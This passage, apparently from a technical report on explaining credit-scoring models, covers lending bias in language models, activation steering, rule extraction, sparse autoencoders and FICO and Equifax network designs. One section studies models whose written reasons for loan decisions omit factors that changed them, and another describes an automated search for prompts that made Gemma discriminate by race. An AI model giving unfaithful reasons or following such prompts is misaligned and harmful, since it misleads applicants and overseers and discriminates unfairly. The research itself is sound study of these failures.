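Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants by up to 6 points. Some models also favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. The researchers used one language model to write the paired versions of the applications and another to check them, but they acknowledge that some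 pairs may have differed in more than the trait being tested. On this evidence, a lender can't assume that a result for one model or prompt will hold for another.

### Finding and editing a race direction

Equal approval rates don't show whether a model's hidden layers distinguish applicants by race. For each layer of Gemma, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for the White-name application from those for the Black-name application and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. At the two layers where they compared the difference with the size of the activations, it was only about 1% as large.

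They then added multiples of the difference to the activations (*h*′ = *h* + α*v*). Setting α to 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-name applicants into refusals. Pushing refused Black-name applications in the opposite direction changed far fewer decisions. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, showed the opposite asymmetry. Its approvals for Black-name applicants were the easiest to reverse. Llama 3.1 8B no longer reliably produced one of the two permitted answers, so its test gave no clear result.

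A multiple of 40 is a very strong push, roughly 40% of the size of the activations at layer 24. The unaltered pairs show that the difference leaves nearly every decision unchanged at its natural strength. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's later layers can respond to this direction, but not that race affected the original decisions. The example network could similarly be pushed into refusing a low-utilisation applicant.

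As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with differences between two White names or two Black names, which reversed far fewer approvals. This makes it less likely that just any change of name would reverse them. But these differences were much shorter, so adding the same multiple would have changed the hidden layer's values less. A fairer comparison would scale all the differences to the same length.

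They also had a second language model search for instructions that would create a racial gap in approvals. In the most successful of four runs, the instructions never mentioned race but told Gemma to consider the applicant's name and "social credibility". Gemma then approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names. The least successful run produced a gap of less than two percentage points. A lender that has tested one prompt would need to repeat the test when it changes the wording.

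Cook and Kazinnik tried to reduce the gaps by editing the activations. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in race, found the main direction along which the activations changed, and added or subtracted a small amount of it at each layer. The names of the two universities also shifted the activations along this direction. The table gives their results when the models received the applicant's full financial details and race.

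| Model | Average gap before editing (basis points) | After editing | Applicants with different rates before editing (of 197) | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 75 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 52 | 19 |

The averages measure the size of the gap, regardless of which version paid more. Across all the experiments, editing reduced the average gap by about a third. It never eliminated the differences, and in one experiment that used universities, it increased the number of applicants whose rates differed between versions from 58 to 72. These results may overstate the benefit of editing, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength of the edit using the same applicants on which they measured its effect. The simulated applicants had no repayment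 records, so the experiments can't show whether editing changed how well the models' rates matched the risk of default.

The procedure would also be hard for a US lender to use. Cook and Kazinnik edited the activations for only one of the two racial groups. A lender that did this would need to know each applicant's race and would treat applicants differently because of it. Applying the same edit to everyone would avoid that problem, but it would be a different procedure that needs its own test.

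### Whether a model's stated reasons match its decision

A language model can write out reasons for a loan decision, but those reasons may omit something that changed it. Arcuschin and colleagues changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that shifted decisions but that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the reversed cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's strengths in the other.

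Mentioning a characteristic doesn't prove that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographic details and then called them irrelevant to the loan. The study by Arcuschin and colleagues compares written reasons with decisions and doesn't examine activations, so it can't identify the calculation behind a shift in decisions. It cites work on hiring by Karvonen and Marks, who found that internal representations of demographic characteristics caused similar biases.

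Research on general tasks suggests why written reasons can be incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can readily put into words. For each word, they calculated the direction in the activations that, on average, most directly makes the model more likely to output it, immediately or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the representation of a typical concept, yet they largely determined what the model reported. When the researchers asked the model to think of something and name it, replacing this small part with the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest.

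They also gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was equally readable in both tasks. Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must have used another representation of it.

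Removing a race direction from a lending model may therefore be an inconclusive test. Decisions might stay the same because the model does not use race, or because they depend on a different representation of it. Gurnee and colleagues did not test loan decisions, so it is unclear how often this would happen in lending. A lender that wants to use a language model's written reasons in an adverse action notice should test them by changing each cited factor in the application and seeing whether the decision changes. It should also change details the reasons leave out, such as the applicant's name, because a written explanation is most likely to miss their influence.

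## Breaking a trained hidden layer into rules or sparse features

A lender that has already trained a network can try to translate the network's hidden layer into statements a person can read. Rule extraction turns the layer's activations into if-then rules. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on those activations, that represents them as a combination of a few features. The lender then tries to name each feature.

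Rule extraction is the older of the two approaches, and researchers applied it to credit early. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003), Baesens, Setiono and colleagues turned trained credit networks into rules and then into decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes.

### Turning activations into rules

The classic way to extract rules from a hidden layer has four steps, and the example network is small enough to work through by hand.

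The analyst first prunes the network by deleting connections that hardly affect its accuracy, so that each hidden unit depends on only a few inputs. The example network needs no pruning, because h1 does not depend on length of history and h2 does not depend on missed payments.

The analyst then sorts each unit's activations into a few groups. Suppose an activation counts as high if it is above 0.25 for h1 or above 0.5 for h2.

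The third step is to write rules that link these groups to the decision. The lender refuses anyone with a score above 0, which happens when 4h1 + 2h2 exceeds 2. This sum is always above 2 when both units are high and never when both are low. When only one is high, the decision depends on the exact values. Applicant B is one of these mixed cases, and the network approves B, so the analyst might settle on the rule "refuse if h1 and h2 are both high, and otherwise approve".

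Finally, the analyst substitutes the inputs for the hidden units. Since h1 is high when *u* + *m* exceeds 1.25 and h2 is high when *u* + *a* exceeds 1, the rule becomes:

refuse if *u* + *m* > 1.25 and *u* + *a* > 1

This rule gives the right decision for all four applicants in the first section's table, but the wrong one for an applicant with *u* = 1, *m* = 0 and *a* = 1. The network gives that applicant a score of 1 and a refusal, while the rule gives an approval.

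Researchers measure such errors by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree. If every combination of the three inputs were equally common, this rule's fidelity would be 86%. That figure makes the rule look better than it is, because a rule that approved everyone would agree with the network 65% of the time, and this one reproduces only 60% of the network's refusals.

Many methods also limit each condition to a single input, because "utilisation above 75%" is easier to read than a sum. One such rule is "refuse if *u* > 0.75, *m* > 0.5 and *a* > 0.25". It never refuses anyone the network would approve, but it catches only 27% of the network's refusals. The analyst can add more rules to catch the rest, but each rule covers a box-shaped region, and filling the space behind a sloping boundary takes many boxes.

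### Why the number of rules grows

Most of the methods reviewed in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. For each additional layer, the analyst has to repeat the work of replacing conditions on one layer with rules on the layer before it. Suppose a rule has three conditions on the second hidden layer, and each condition takes ten rules on the first layer to express. Each condition can then be met in ten ways, so the one rule becomes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules.

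*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) identifies this multiplication as the reason two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, take exponentially longer as networks get deeper. The paper's method, ECLAIRE, avoids it by labeling each training case "yes" if all three conditions hold and "no" otherwise, then fitting one decision tree that predicts the label from the inputs. If the tree has ten branches that end in "yes", the original rule becomes ten rules instead of a thousand.

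The comparison covered six tasks, none involving credit. It also included a decision tree trained only to copy the network's outputs, without using the hidden layers. The table gives the fidelity and average number of rules for four of the tasks.

| Task | Tree fitted to outputs only | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR pattern | 53%, no usable rules | 88.2%, 3,337 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
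| Breast cancer subtype | 93.0%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 1,573 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81.1%, 3,617 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules | 87.3%, 1,183 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |

The XOR task best shows the benefit of using hidden layers to extract rules. The correct answer depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was above 0.5, and eight other inputs were irrelevant. The tree fitted to the network's outputs found nothing because neither input is predictive on its own, while ECLAIRE recovered most of the pattern from the hidden activations. But ECLAIRE used 87 rules for a pattern that two rules and a default can express.

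On the other tasks in the table, the hidden layers added little. For MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE needed almost ten times as many rules as the simple tree to gain half a percentage point of fidelity. On a sixth task, letter recognition, ECLAIRE's standard version did worse than the simple tree. Unless a lender suspected an interaction like XOR, it would probably get a more useful summary from the simple tree.

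Credit networks are often shallow, so depth may be less of a problem for lenders than for others. The number of rules is still a problem. A validator can read 48 rules, but few people could keep 1,485 in mind while judging whether a model makes economic sense.

The rules may also change for reasons unrelated to the network. On the XOR task, REM-D extracted an average of 3,337 rules, with a standard deviation of 6,281. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the method, since decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their training data and REM-D multiplies the differences at each substitution. ECLAIRE's rule counts varied far less, which supports this explanation. Earlier researchers thought that some networks' hidden layers were harder to interpret than others.

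### Checking an extracted rule

Researchers still extract rules from neural networks, often without using the hidden layers. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) start with random rule sets and repeatedly recombine and alter them, keeping those that best match a network's outputs. A second objective favours rule sets with fewer conditions. They tested the method on three medical datasets and report that the rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, particularly for unusual patients.

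The rules' higher accuracy is useful if they replace the network, but it is a drawback if they are meant to explain it, because rules can only be more accurate than a network by disagreeing with it. If a lender refuses applicants with the network and explains the refusals with the rules, the reasons it gives will sometimes describe a different decision. The proxy models in McBurnett and colleagues' test had the same problem.

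A fidelity score is measured on a sample of cases, so a rule may still fail for applicants outside that sample. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied how hard it is to prove that an extracted rule holds for every possible input, and knew of no earlier work on verifying such rules. For ReLU networks, the problem is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can find one, or prove that none exists, in a reasonable time for every network.

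The check is difficult because the hidden units can have far too many on-or-off patterns to test them all, although testing any one pattern is fast. The result also applies to the claim that raising an input, such as the number of missed payments, never lowers the score, which a lender might well want to prove.

This is a worst-case result, and some networks are easy to check. In the example network, raising an input never lowers the score. To check the rule "*u* > 0.75, *m* > 0.5 and *a* > 0.25", an analyst therefore only has to look at the lowest corner of the box, where the score is exactly 0. Everyone inside the box scores higher, so the lender refuses them all. A trained network usually has both positive and negative weights, which removes this shortcut.

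### Sparse autoencoders

Rule extraction sets thresholds on individual hidden units, which is a poor starting point if one unit responds to several facts or if several units jointly represent one fact. The 2023 review makes this objection and recommends methods that use only a deep network's outputs. A sparse autoencoder tries to avoid the problem by searching for directions in the layer rather than relying on individual units.

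It takes a layer's activations as input and tries to reproduce them as output. In between, it has a hidden layer of its own, usually larger than the one under study. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, use this version:

encoder: *f* = ReLU(*Mh* + *b*)

decoder: *ĥ* = *M*ᵀ*f*

Here *h* is the list of activations and *f* is the list of features. Each row of *M* is one feature's direction, and *b* adjusts how strong a feature must be before it registers. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, the reconstruction. Training typically minimises

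‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (sum of the values in *f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero for any one applicant. A larger λ leaves fewer features to interpret but makes the reconstruction worse.

In the earlier example, two units stored three facts, and bankruptcy had the direction (0, 1). If the rows of *M* are the three directions and *b* is zero, the activations (0, 1) give *f* = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (0, 1). The autoencoder turns two ambiguous units into three features, one of which represents bankruptcy. Nobody has to supply the directions, because training searches for them.

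But training may not find the directions a lender hopes for. An applicant with a bankruptcy and a disputed debt has activations of (0.87, 0.5). A decoder can rebuild this point from the two separate directions, each at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or from a single direction that passes through the point, for a penalty of λ. If many applicants have both, the autoencoder may therefore learn a combined feature, and the bankruptcy feature will then fail to activate for some applicants with a bankruptcy.

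Even when an autoencoder finds the right feature directions, it can still get the features' values wrong, because overlapping features can partly cancel one another before it separates them. This happened in Cui and colleagues' example.

The features also come without names. For a language model, researchers usually give another language model the passages in which a feature is most active and ask it to describe the feature. They then test whether the description predicts the feature's activation in new passages. A table of loan applications has no passages, so XNNTab, the network that Elhadri and colleagues built, describes its features with rules.

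### XNNTab on German credit data

Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven public datasets, including German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants. Black and colleagues found a lot of disagreement between retrained networks on that dataset.

The model starts as an ordinary trained network with hidden layers of 174, 180 and 19 units. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the last of these layers and expands its 19 activations into 57 features. Both parts are then frozen, and the output layer is retrained to work from the reconstructed activations *ĥ* instead of the original ones.

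The last step merges the decoder with the output layer. The decoder computes *ĥ* = *M*ᵀ*f*, and the output layer multiplies *ĥ* by its weights *W*. Both calculations are weighted sums, so a single table of weights, *WM*ᵀ, can replace them. For example, if the output weights for two hidden units are 2 and 1, and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the feature's merged weight is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The final stage of the model is now a scorecard with 57 lines, one for each feature.

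To describe a feature, Elhadri and colleagues collected the applicants who activated it most strongly. They ran a program that searches for short rules that match only applicants in this group, and kept the rule that covered the largest share of the group. They repeated this with five activation thresholds and chose the one at which the most features had a rule. On German Credit, the rules had two or three conditions.

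The performance measure was macro F1. The F1 score for a class, such as bad borrowers, combines the share of the model's "bad" labels that are correct with the share of bad borrowers it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the good and bad classes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Macro F1 on German Credit |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.716 |
| Logistic regression | 0.701 |
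| XNNTab | 0.700 |
| Plain neural network | 0.693 |
| Random forest | 0.657 |
| Single decision tree | 0.645 |

Breaking up the hidden layer did not measurably reduce performance here. But the standard deviation reached 0.032 in some experiments, so the gaps between the top four models may well be noise. XNNTab also did no better than logistic regression, which is readable without an autoencoder. On this evidence, logistic regression is the better choice for a lender with a dataset like German Credit.

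XNNTab's advantage was clearer on a dataset of bank customers who might close their accounts, where it scored 0.752 against 0.601 for logistic regression. A large credit dataset with strong interactions might give a similar result, but German Credit is too small to test this.

### How much the rules explain

Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab "fully interpretable", and part of that claim is well supported. The final score is exactly the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. If a feature's weight is 2.0 and its activation falls by 0.5, the score falls by exactly 1.0. A validator can therefore calculate a feature's effect without adding directions to the layer, as the tests on language models do, and risking activations the network would never produce. The explanation also describes the model that makes the decision, provided the lender scores applicants with XNNTab itself and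 not the network it came from.

The labels are much weaker than the arithmetic. The model uses some features that have no rule. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are "not always complete" but don't report how many of the German Credit features lack a rule.

The rules that do exist describe only some of the people who activate a feature. No rules or coverage figures are available for German Credit, but they are for Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules listed for Adult each covered between 24% and 82% of the people who strongly activated the feature. The rule with the lowest coverage was "female, aged 18 or under and working 24 hours a week or less". It fitted only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activated its feature, and the other 742 were male, older or worked longer hours. If a lender gave this rule as a reason for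 refusal, the reason would be false for about three-quarters of those 978 people.

Different features can also have almost the same label. Three of the Adult features describe unmarried people with limited education, and their rules differ mainly in whether the age limit is 31, 34 or 37. We can't tell from the labels why the model has three such features or when they diverge. In their earlier workshop paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that several rules are redundant and suggest pruning them.

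Decisions on German Credit involved 19 active features on average, and never fewer than 13. With 2.9 conditions per rule, a reader would have to go through about 55 conditions to follow an average decision. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. A lender could list only the four features that contributed most to the score, but each would be a combination such as "short history, low savings and a long loan". The lender would then have to decide which of these inputs to name, a problem that attribution methods address directly.

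A rule can also fit by chance. The program accepted a rule if every applicant it matched belonged to the feature's group and those applicants made up at least 20% of the group. If a feature is strongly active for only ten applicants, a rule that matches two of them and no one else would pass. German Credit has about 20 inputs, many with several categories, so a search through pairs and triples of conditions could easily find such a rule by chance. The published coverage figures come from the same training data that produced the rules. Testing each rule on new applicants, as researchers do with descriptions of language-model features, would show which rules fit only by chance.

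All of this concerns only the last hidden layer. Nobody has described how the two larger layers before it, with 174 and 180 units, compute the features. Elhadri and colleagues also "assume that monosemanticity holds for tabular data", meaning that each feature responds to one thing. The low coverage of some rules is a reason to doubt this assumption, although a feature might respond to a single thing that three conditions can't express.

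These limits matter less to a validator than to an applicant. A validator who found a feature that was active mostly for young women would have a good lead, even if the rule fitted only a quarter of the group. They could look up the feature's weight and then test whether changing only the applicant's sex changed the scores.

### Whether the same features come back

A lender that trains the autoencoder twice might get two different dictionaries, just as retrained networks ended up with different hidden units. The evidence comes from language models, where the autoencoders are far larger. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

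Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data helps. They trained autoencoders on activations from three language models, using 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. For each comparison, they paired the two autoencoders' features to maximize the total similarity between their directions, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

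The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a type of autoencoder that enforces sparsity by keeping only the strongest features.

| Training tokens | ReLU: has a counterpart | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: has a counterpart | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

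More data made the features more reproducible. But with 50 million tokens, over half of the ReLU features and 71% of the BatchTopK features still failed the stricter test. The autoencoders already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the "right" features.

A feature's counterpart can also have a very different meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative words, such as those that come before "than".

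Features that were easier to describe were also not more reliable. More data made features more reproducible but didn't consistently improve their description scores, and the smallest dataset sometimes produced the best scores. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on unusual activations instead of a random sample, the descriptions improved in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions generally got worse. A lender that chose its autoencoder for readable features could end up with one that represents typical applicants less well.

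They also proved that two autoencoders converge on the same features as data grows, given four conditions. Three of these broadly require running the same procedure on representative data and training it successfully. The fourth is that all the best possible solutions have the same features, apart from their order. If two dictionaries achieve the same loss on the whole population, it is impossible to tell which is correct from any amount of data. Nobody has shown that the fourth condition holds for credit networks.

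These percentages don't transfer directly to a lender's network. A layer of 19 units is much simpler than a layer of a language model, so its features should be easier to recover. But even the smallest language-model dataset had at least 76 tokens per feature, while XNNTab had about 650 training applicants for 57 features on German Credit, or about 11 per feature. The language model also stayed fixed, whereas a lender that retrains its network changes the activations as well as the dictionary.

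### Stable groups of features

Two autoencoders may find different features because there are several equally good ways to divide up the same information. For example, they can describe the same plane within the layer using different pairs of directions.

Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies that support this view. Lan and colleagues found that features span similar spaces even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds.

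If lending networks behave like this, a lender could work with groups of features instead of single ones. Suppose two related features add 0.7 and 0.2 to an applicant's score in one run, and their replacements add 0.4 and 0.5 in another, so the group adds 0.9 in both runs. Adding up the contributions of correlated inputs before ranking reason codes works for the same reason.

Groups are harder to name than single directions, though. A rule can describe the applicants at the high end of one direction, but a plane has no high end, and applicants in different parts of it may have little in common. A validator could still measure how much the group affects the score or whether it reveals an applicant's sex. But for an adverse action notice, the lender would need a phrase that is true of the particular applicant, and a stable subspace doesn't provide one.

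Unstable features can't be ignored, because a feature that contributes little on average may still decide the outcome for someone close to the cut-off. A lender could check this by setting the unstable features to zero and counting how many decisions change. Elhadri and colleagues trained XNNTab on five different splits of German Credit but did not report whether the same features, or the same groups of features, appeared in each.

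## Networks built to have readable hidden units

A lender can also restrict a network during training so that its hidden units are readable from the start. FICO limits how many inputs each unit takes in, and Equifax fixes the direction in which each input can move the score. One academic design groups related inputs in advance, and another forces each unit to be an if-then rule. In all four, the explanation comes from the network that makes the decision, which avoids the mismatches McBurnett and colleagues found with a proxy. The designs differ in how much of the hidden layer they make readable, and their designers ran most of the accuracy tests.

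### FICO's limit on inputs

FICO starts with an ordinary network and removes connections until each unit that reads the application has only one or two inputs. Zoldi and Rahman (2021), in *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models*, a FICO patent, set out the procedure. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

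At each training step, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, a weight of 2 loses 0.5% of its value and a weight of 0.02 loses half. Connections that do little to reduce the error therefore disappear.

The modeller keeps every hidden unit that now has at most two inputs. The limit can be higher, but Zoldi and Rahman usually choose two because people struggle to visualise more than two dimensions. For each unit with more inputs, the modeller trains a small separate network to reproduce its activation, again with the penalty, and replaces the unit with that network. If any of the new units have too many inputs, the modeller repeats the process on them.

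*Deep But Explainable* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2019) illustrates this with a mortgage network that has six inputs and three hidden units. After the first round, the unit LF1 depends only on the share of the applicant's accounts that were never delinquent. LF2 combines the number of collections of $500 or more with the total mortgage balance. LF3 still has four inputs, and two more rounds split it into three units with one or two inputs each.

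But LF3 has not gone away. The network still combines the new units into a value that depends on all four inputs. We can see the problem in a smaller case, a unit that computes ReLU(*u* + *m* + *a* − 1). A modeller can replace it with

k1 = ReLU(*u* + *m*)

k2 = ReLU(*a*)

k3 = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 1)

No unit now has more than two incoming connections. Since the inputs are never negative, k3 has the same value as the original unit for every applicant, and it is just as hard to describe. FICO's *Deep Dive*, an article for businesses, calls every node in the finished network interpretable, but k3 is interpretable only in the sense that it has two incoming connections.

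FICO also suggests adding the readable units to an ordinary scorecard as new inputs, which avoids this problem. If a modeller added h1 and h2 from the example network, the scorecard would reproduce the network exactly, without anyone having to think of the combinations first.

The patent acknowledges that a simplified network may lose subtle distinctions between groups of applicants. To address this, it proposes grouping people by their activations in the original network and training a separate simplified network for each group. If a lender assigned new applicants to groups in the same way, the choice of simplified network used to score each applicant would still depend on the original network, whose hidden units are not readable.

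### Three dominant units and their written reasons

FICO's newer design, which Nalborski presented in 2025, also limits how many units matter to each score. Every hidden unit has two or three inputs and a table of written reasons, with one entry for each combination of low, medium and high contributions. Training favours a few units, typically three or four, to match the number of reasons lenders usually give.

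In Nalborski's example, six hidden units contribute the following amounts to one applicant's output. Each contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by its weight.

| Hidden unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| Rank by size, ignoring sign | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

With a limit of three, the method selects units 5, 2 and 1. During training, it strengthens the three largest contributions relative to the rest. Nalborski and his co-author Scott Zoldi say that it also stops units from developing complicated dependencies on one another. When the lender scores an applicant, it looks up each selected unit's state in that unit's table to find the reason.

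The selected units account for 85% of the total absolute size of the contributions, but their sum has the opposite sign from the result. Together they add 0.3, while the three ignored units subtract 0.6, so the total is −0.3. The numbers are illustrative, and training is supposed to shrink the ignored contributions. Still, a lender should count how many decisions would change if it removed the units it doesn't report.

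The ranking also ignores sign, like the weaker versions of SHAP in Blattner and colleagues' test. Unit 5 pushes the output in the opposite direction from units 1 and 2, so whichever direction means more risk, at least one selected unit counts in the applicant's favour and should not appear as a reason for refusal.

In the table for the unit that combines collections with the age of the applicant's credit, the phrases for only three of the nine states cover just factors that raise risk. Three cover just factors that lower it, two cover one of each, and one describes both inputs as typical. The phrases for three units with two inputs each could also include six different inputs, more than the four reasons the CFPB considers useful to an applicant.

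### Equifax's limit on direction

Equifax's NeuroDecision lets a hidden unit take in any number of inputs but fixes whether the score can rise or fall as each input increases, a constraint called monotonicity. Equifax began offering NeuroDecision to customers in March 2018 (Equifax, 2018).

Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, an Equifax patent, impose the constraint on paths. A path runs from one input to the score through one unit in each hidden layer. If the modeller has arranged every input so that higher values mean more risk, a network with two hidden layers must satisfy

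(weight into the first unit) × (weight into the second unit) × (weight into the score) ≥ 0

for every path. The units' activation functions never fall as their inputs rise, so a higher input can't lower the risk score. The example network has only one hidden layer, so each of its paths has two weights. The path from utilisation through h1 gives 1 × 4 = 4, and the other three paths are positive too.

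Training enforces the rule by adding λ times a penalty that tracks the most negative path. The modeller raises λ if any path is still negative and lowers it if the network fits the data too poorly. Anyone can then prove the direction of each effect from the signs of the weights, which avoids the difficult check that Wurm studied.

The constraint also rules out some alternative arrangements of the same hidden layer. The rewritten example network contains g2 = ReLU(1 − *u* − *m*), with a weight of 4 in the score. The path from utilisation through g2 therefore has a weight of −1 × 4 = −4, which violates the constraint.

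A validator can therefore know that if a hidden unit affects the score, all of its incoming weights must have the same sign, so its activation either rises with every risk factor it takes in or falls with every one. FICO's *Trusted AI* describes a similar constraint that gives each unit a "polarity" and re-estimates it after every round of training.

But a unit's polarity does not determine its meaning. For example, one network can compute the score −3 + 2*u* + 2*m* + 2*a* with the units ReLU(*u* + *m*) and ReLU(*a*), and another with ReLU(*u*) and ReLU(*m* + *a*), giving each unit a weight of 2. Both networks satisfy the constraint and give every applicant the same score, yet a validator might label a unit "heavy borrowing with missed payments" in the first and "missed payments with a short history" in the second.

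For a refused applicant, it may be enough to know whether each input raises or lowers the score. In a test on subprime car loans, McBurnett and colleagues removed the constraint but kept the same 56 inputs. In the unconstrained network, a consumer's score first rose and then fell as the time since their last on-time payment increased. An unconstrained boosted-tree model for European personal loans counted higher loan payments relative to income in one consumer's favor. A lender would find it hard to explain either result in a letter to an applicant.

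McBurnett and colleagues go further and claim that a consumer who acts on the reasons from a properly constrained model will always improve their score. The constraint ensures only that improving one input doesn't make the score worse if the others stay the same. In the example network, an applicant with low utilisation gains nothing by clearing missed payments. A single action, such as closing an account, may also change several inputs at once.

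### Inputs without a single direction

The constraint also requires the modeller to know the right direction for each input. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, an Equifax presentation on UK credit data, gives card utilisation as an awkward case. Default rates are lowest at around 10–20% utilisation and rise on either side. Miller splits the input in two:

lower part = min(utilisation, 10)

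upper part = max(utilisation, 10)

Someone at 4% utilisation has a lower value of 4 and an upper value of 10, and someone at 50% has a lower value of 10 and an upper value of 50. Risk can then fall as the lower value rises and increase as the upper value rises. This works only because someone found the turning point in the data.

Categories have no natural order, so Miller ranks them using a logistic regression and applies that ranking to everyone. If living with parents is a good sign for a 20-year-old and a bad one for a 50-year-old, the network can't represent both. The constraint removes real reversals like this along with those that are only noise. Equifax would probably regard many of them as noise, and it would often be right.

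Equifax (2019) describes a method that relaxes the constraint to produce "explainable concepts instead of simply explainable attributes", and claims that this substantially improves the model. If that is right, the stricter constraint made the model somewhat less accurate.

### Hidden units as subscales

The most readable of these hidden layers comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They choose what each hidden unit will measure before training starts. Using FICO's public data on about 10,000 home-equity credit lines, they sort 23 inputs into ten groups called subscales. The "delinquency" subscale, for example, contains four measures of late payment. Each subscale is a small scorecard that estimates the probability of default from its own inputs:

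*r*ₖ = 1/(1 + e^−(*b*ₖ + points for the inputs in subscale *k*))

A second layer combines the ten estimates:

probability of default = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + α₁*r*₁ + … + α₁₀*r*₁₀))

None of the α weights can be negative, so a higher subscale estimate never lowers the final probability.

The points for each input depend on the band its value falls in. One input is an external risk estimate, where higher values are safer. An applicant gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81, and everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094. An applicant at 33 is below all four thresholds and gets a total of 1.799 points, while an applicant at 72 is below only two and gets 0.269. Because the points for the four thresholds can't be negative, the total for this input can only fall or stay the same as the estimate rises.

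A validator can check each line of this model, as with a scorecard, and see which part of the application raised the predicted risk. One applicant in the paper has a predicted default risk of 95.2%. The subscales for delinquency and length of credit history add the most to this applicant's final score, 1.973 and 1.947 respectively. The method then lists two factors from each subscale as reasons. For credit history, these are an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the first condition also meets the second, so the list of four contains only three distinct reasons.

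The meaning of a subscale's estimate is less obvious. The delinquency subscale estimates risk from late payments alone. If people who pay late also tend to use most of their credit, the estimate will include some of the risk that comes with high utilisation. An estimate of 80% therefore describes people with a similar payment record and doesn't isolate the effect of paying late. Chen and colleagues also include an optional final stage that trains all the subscales together, after which a subscale's output may no longer be a good estimate of default on its own. The external risk estimate is itself a summary that someone else calculated, so a reader can see how the model uses that number but not where it came from.

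The model can't represent interactions between subscales either. If utilisation and missed payments belong to different subscales, it can't capture the combination that h1 captures in the example network. A modeller who suspected such an interaction could put both inputs in one subscale.

### Hidden units as rules or curves

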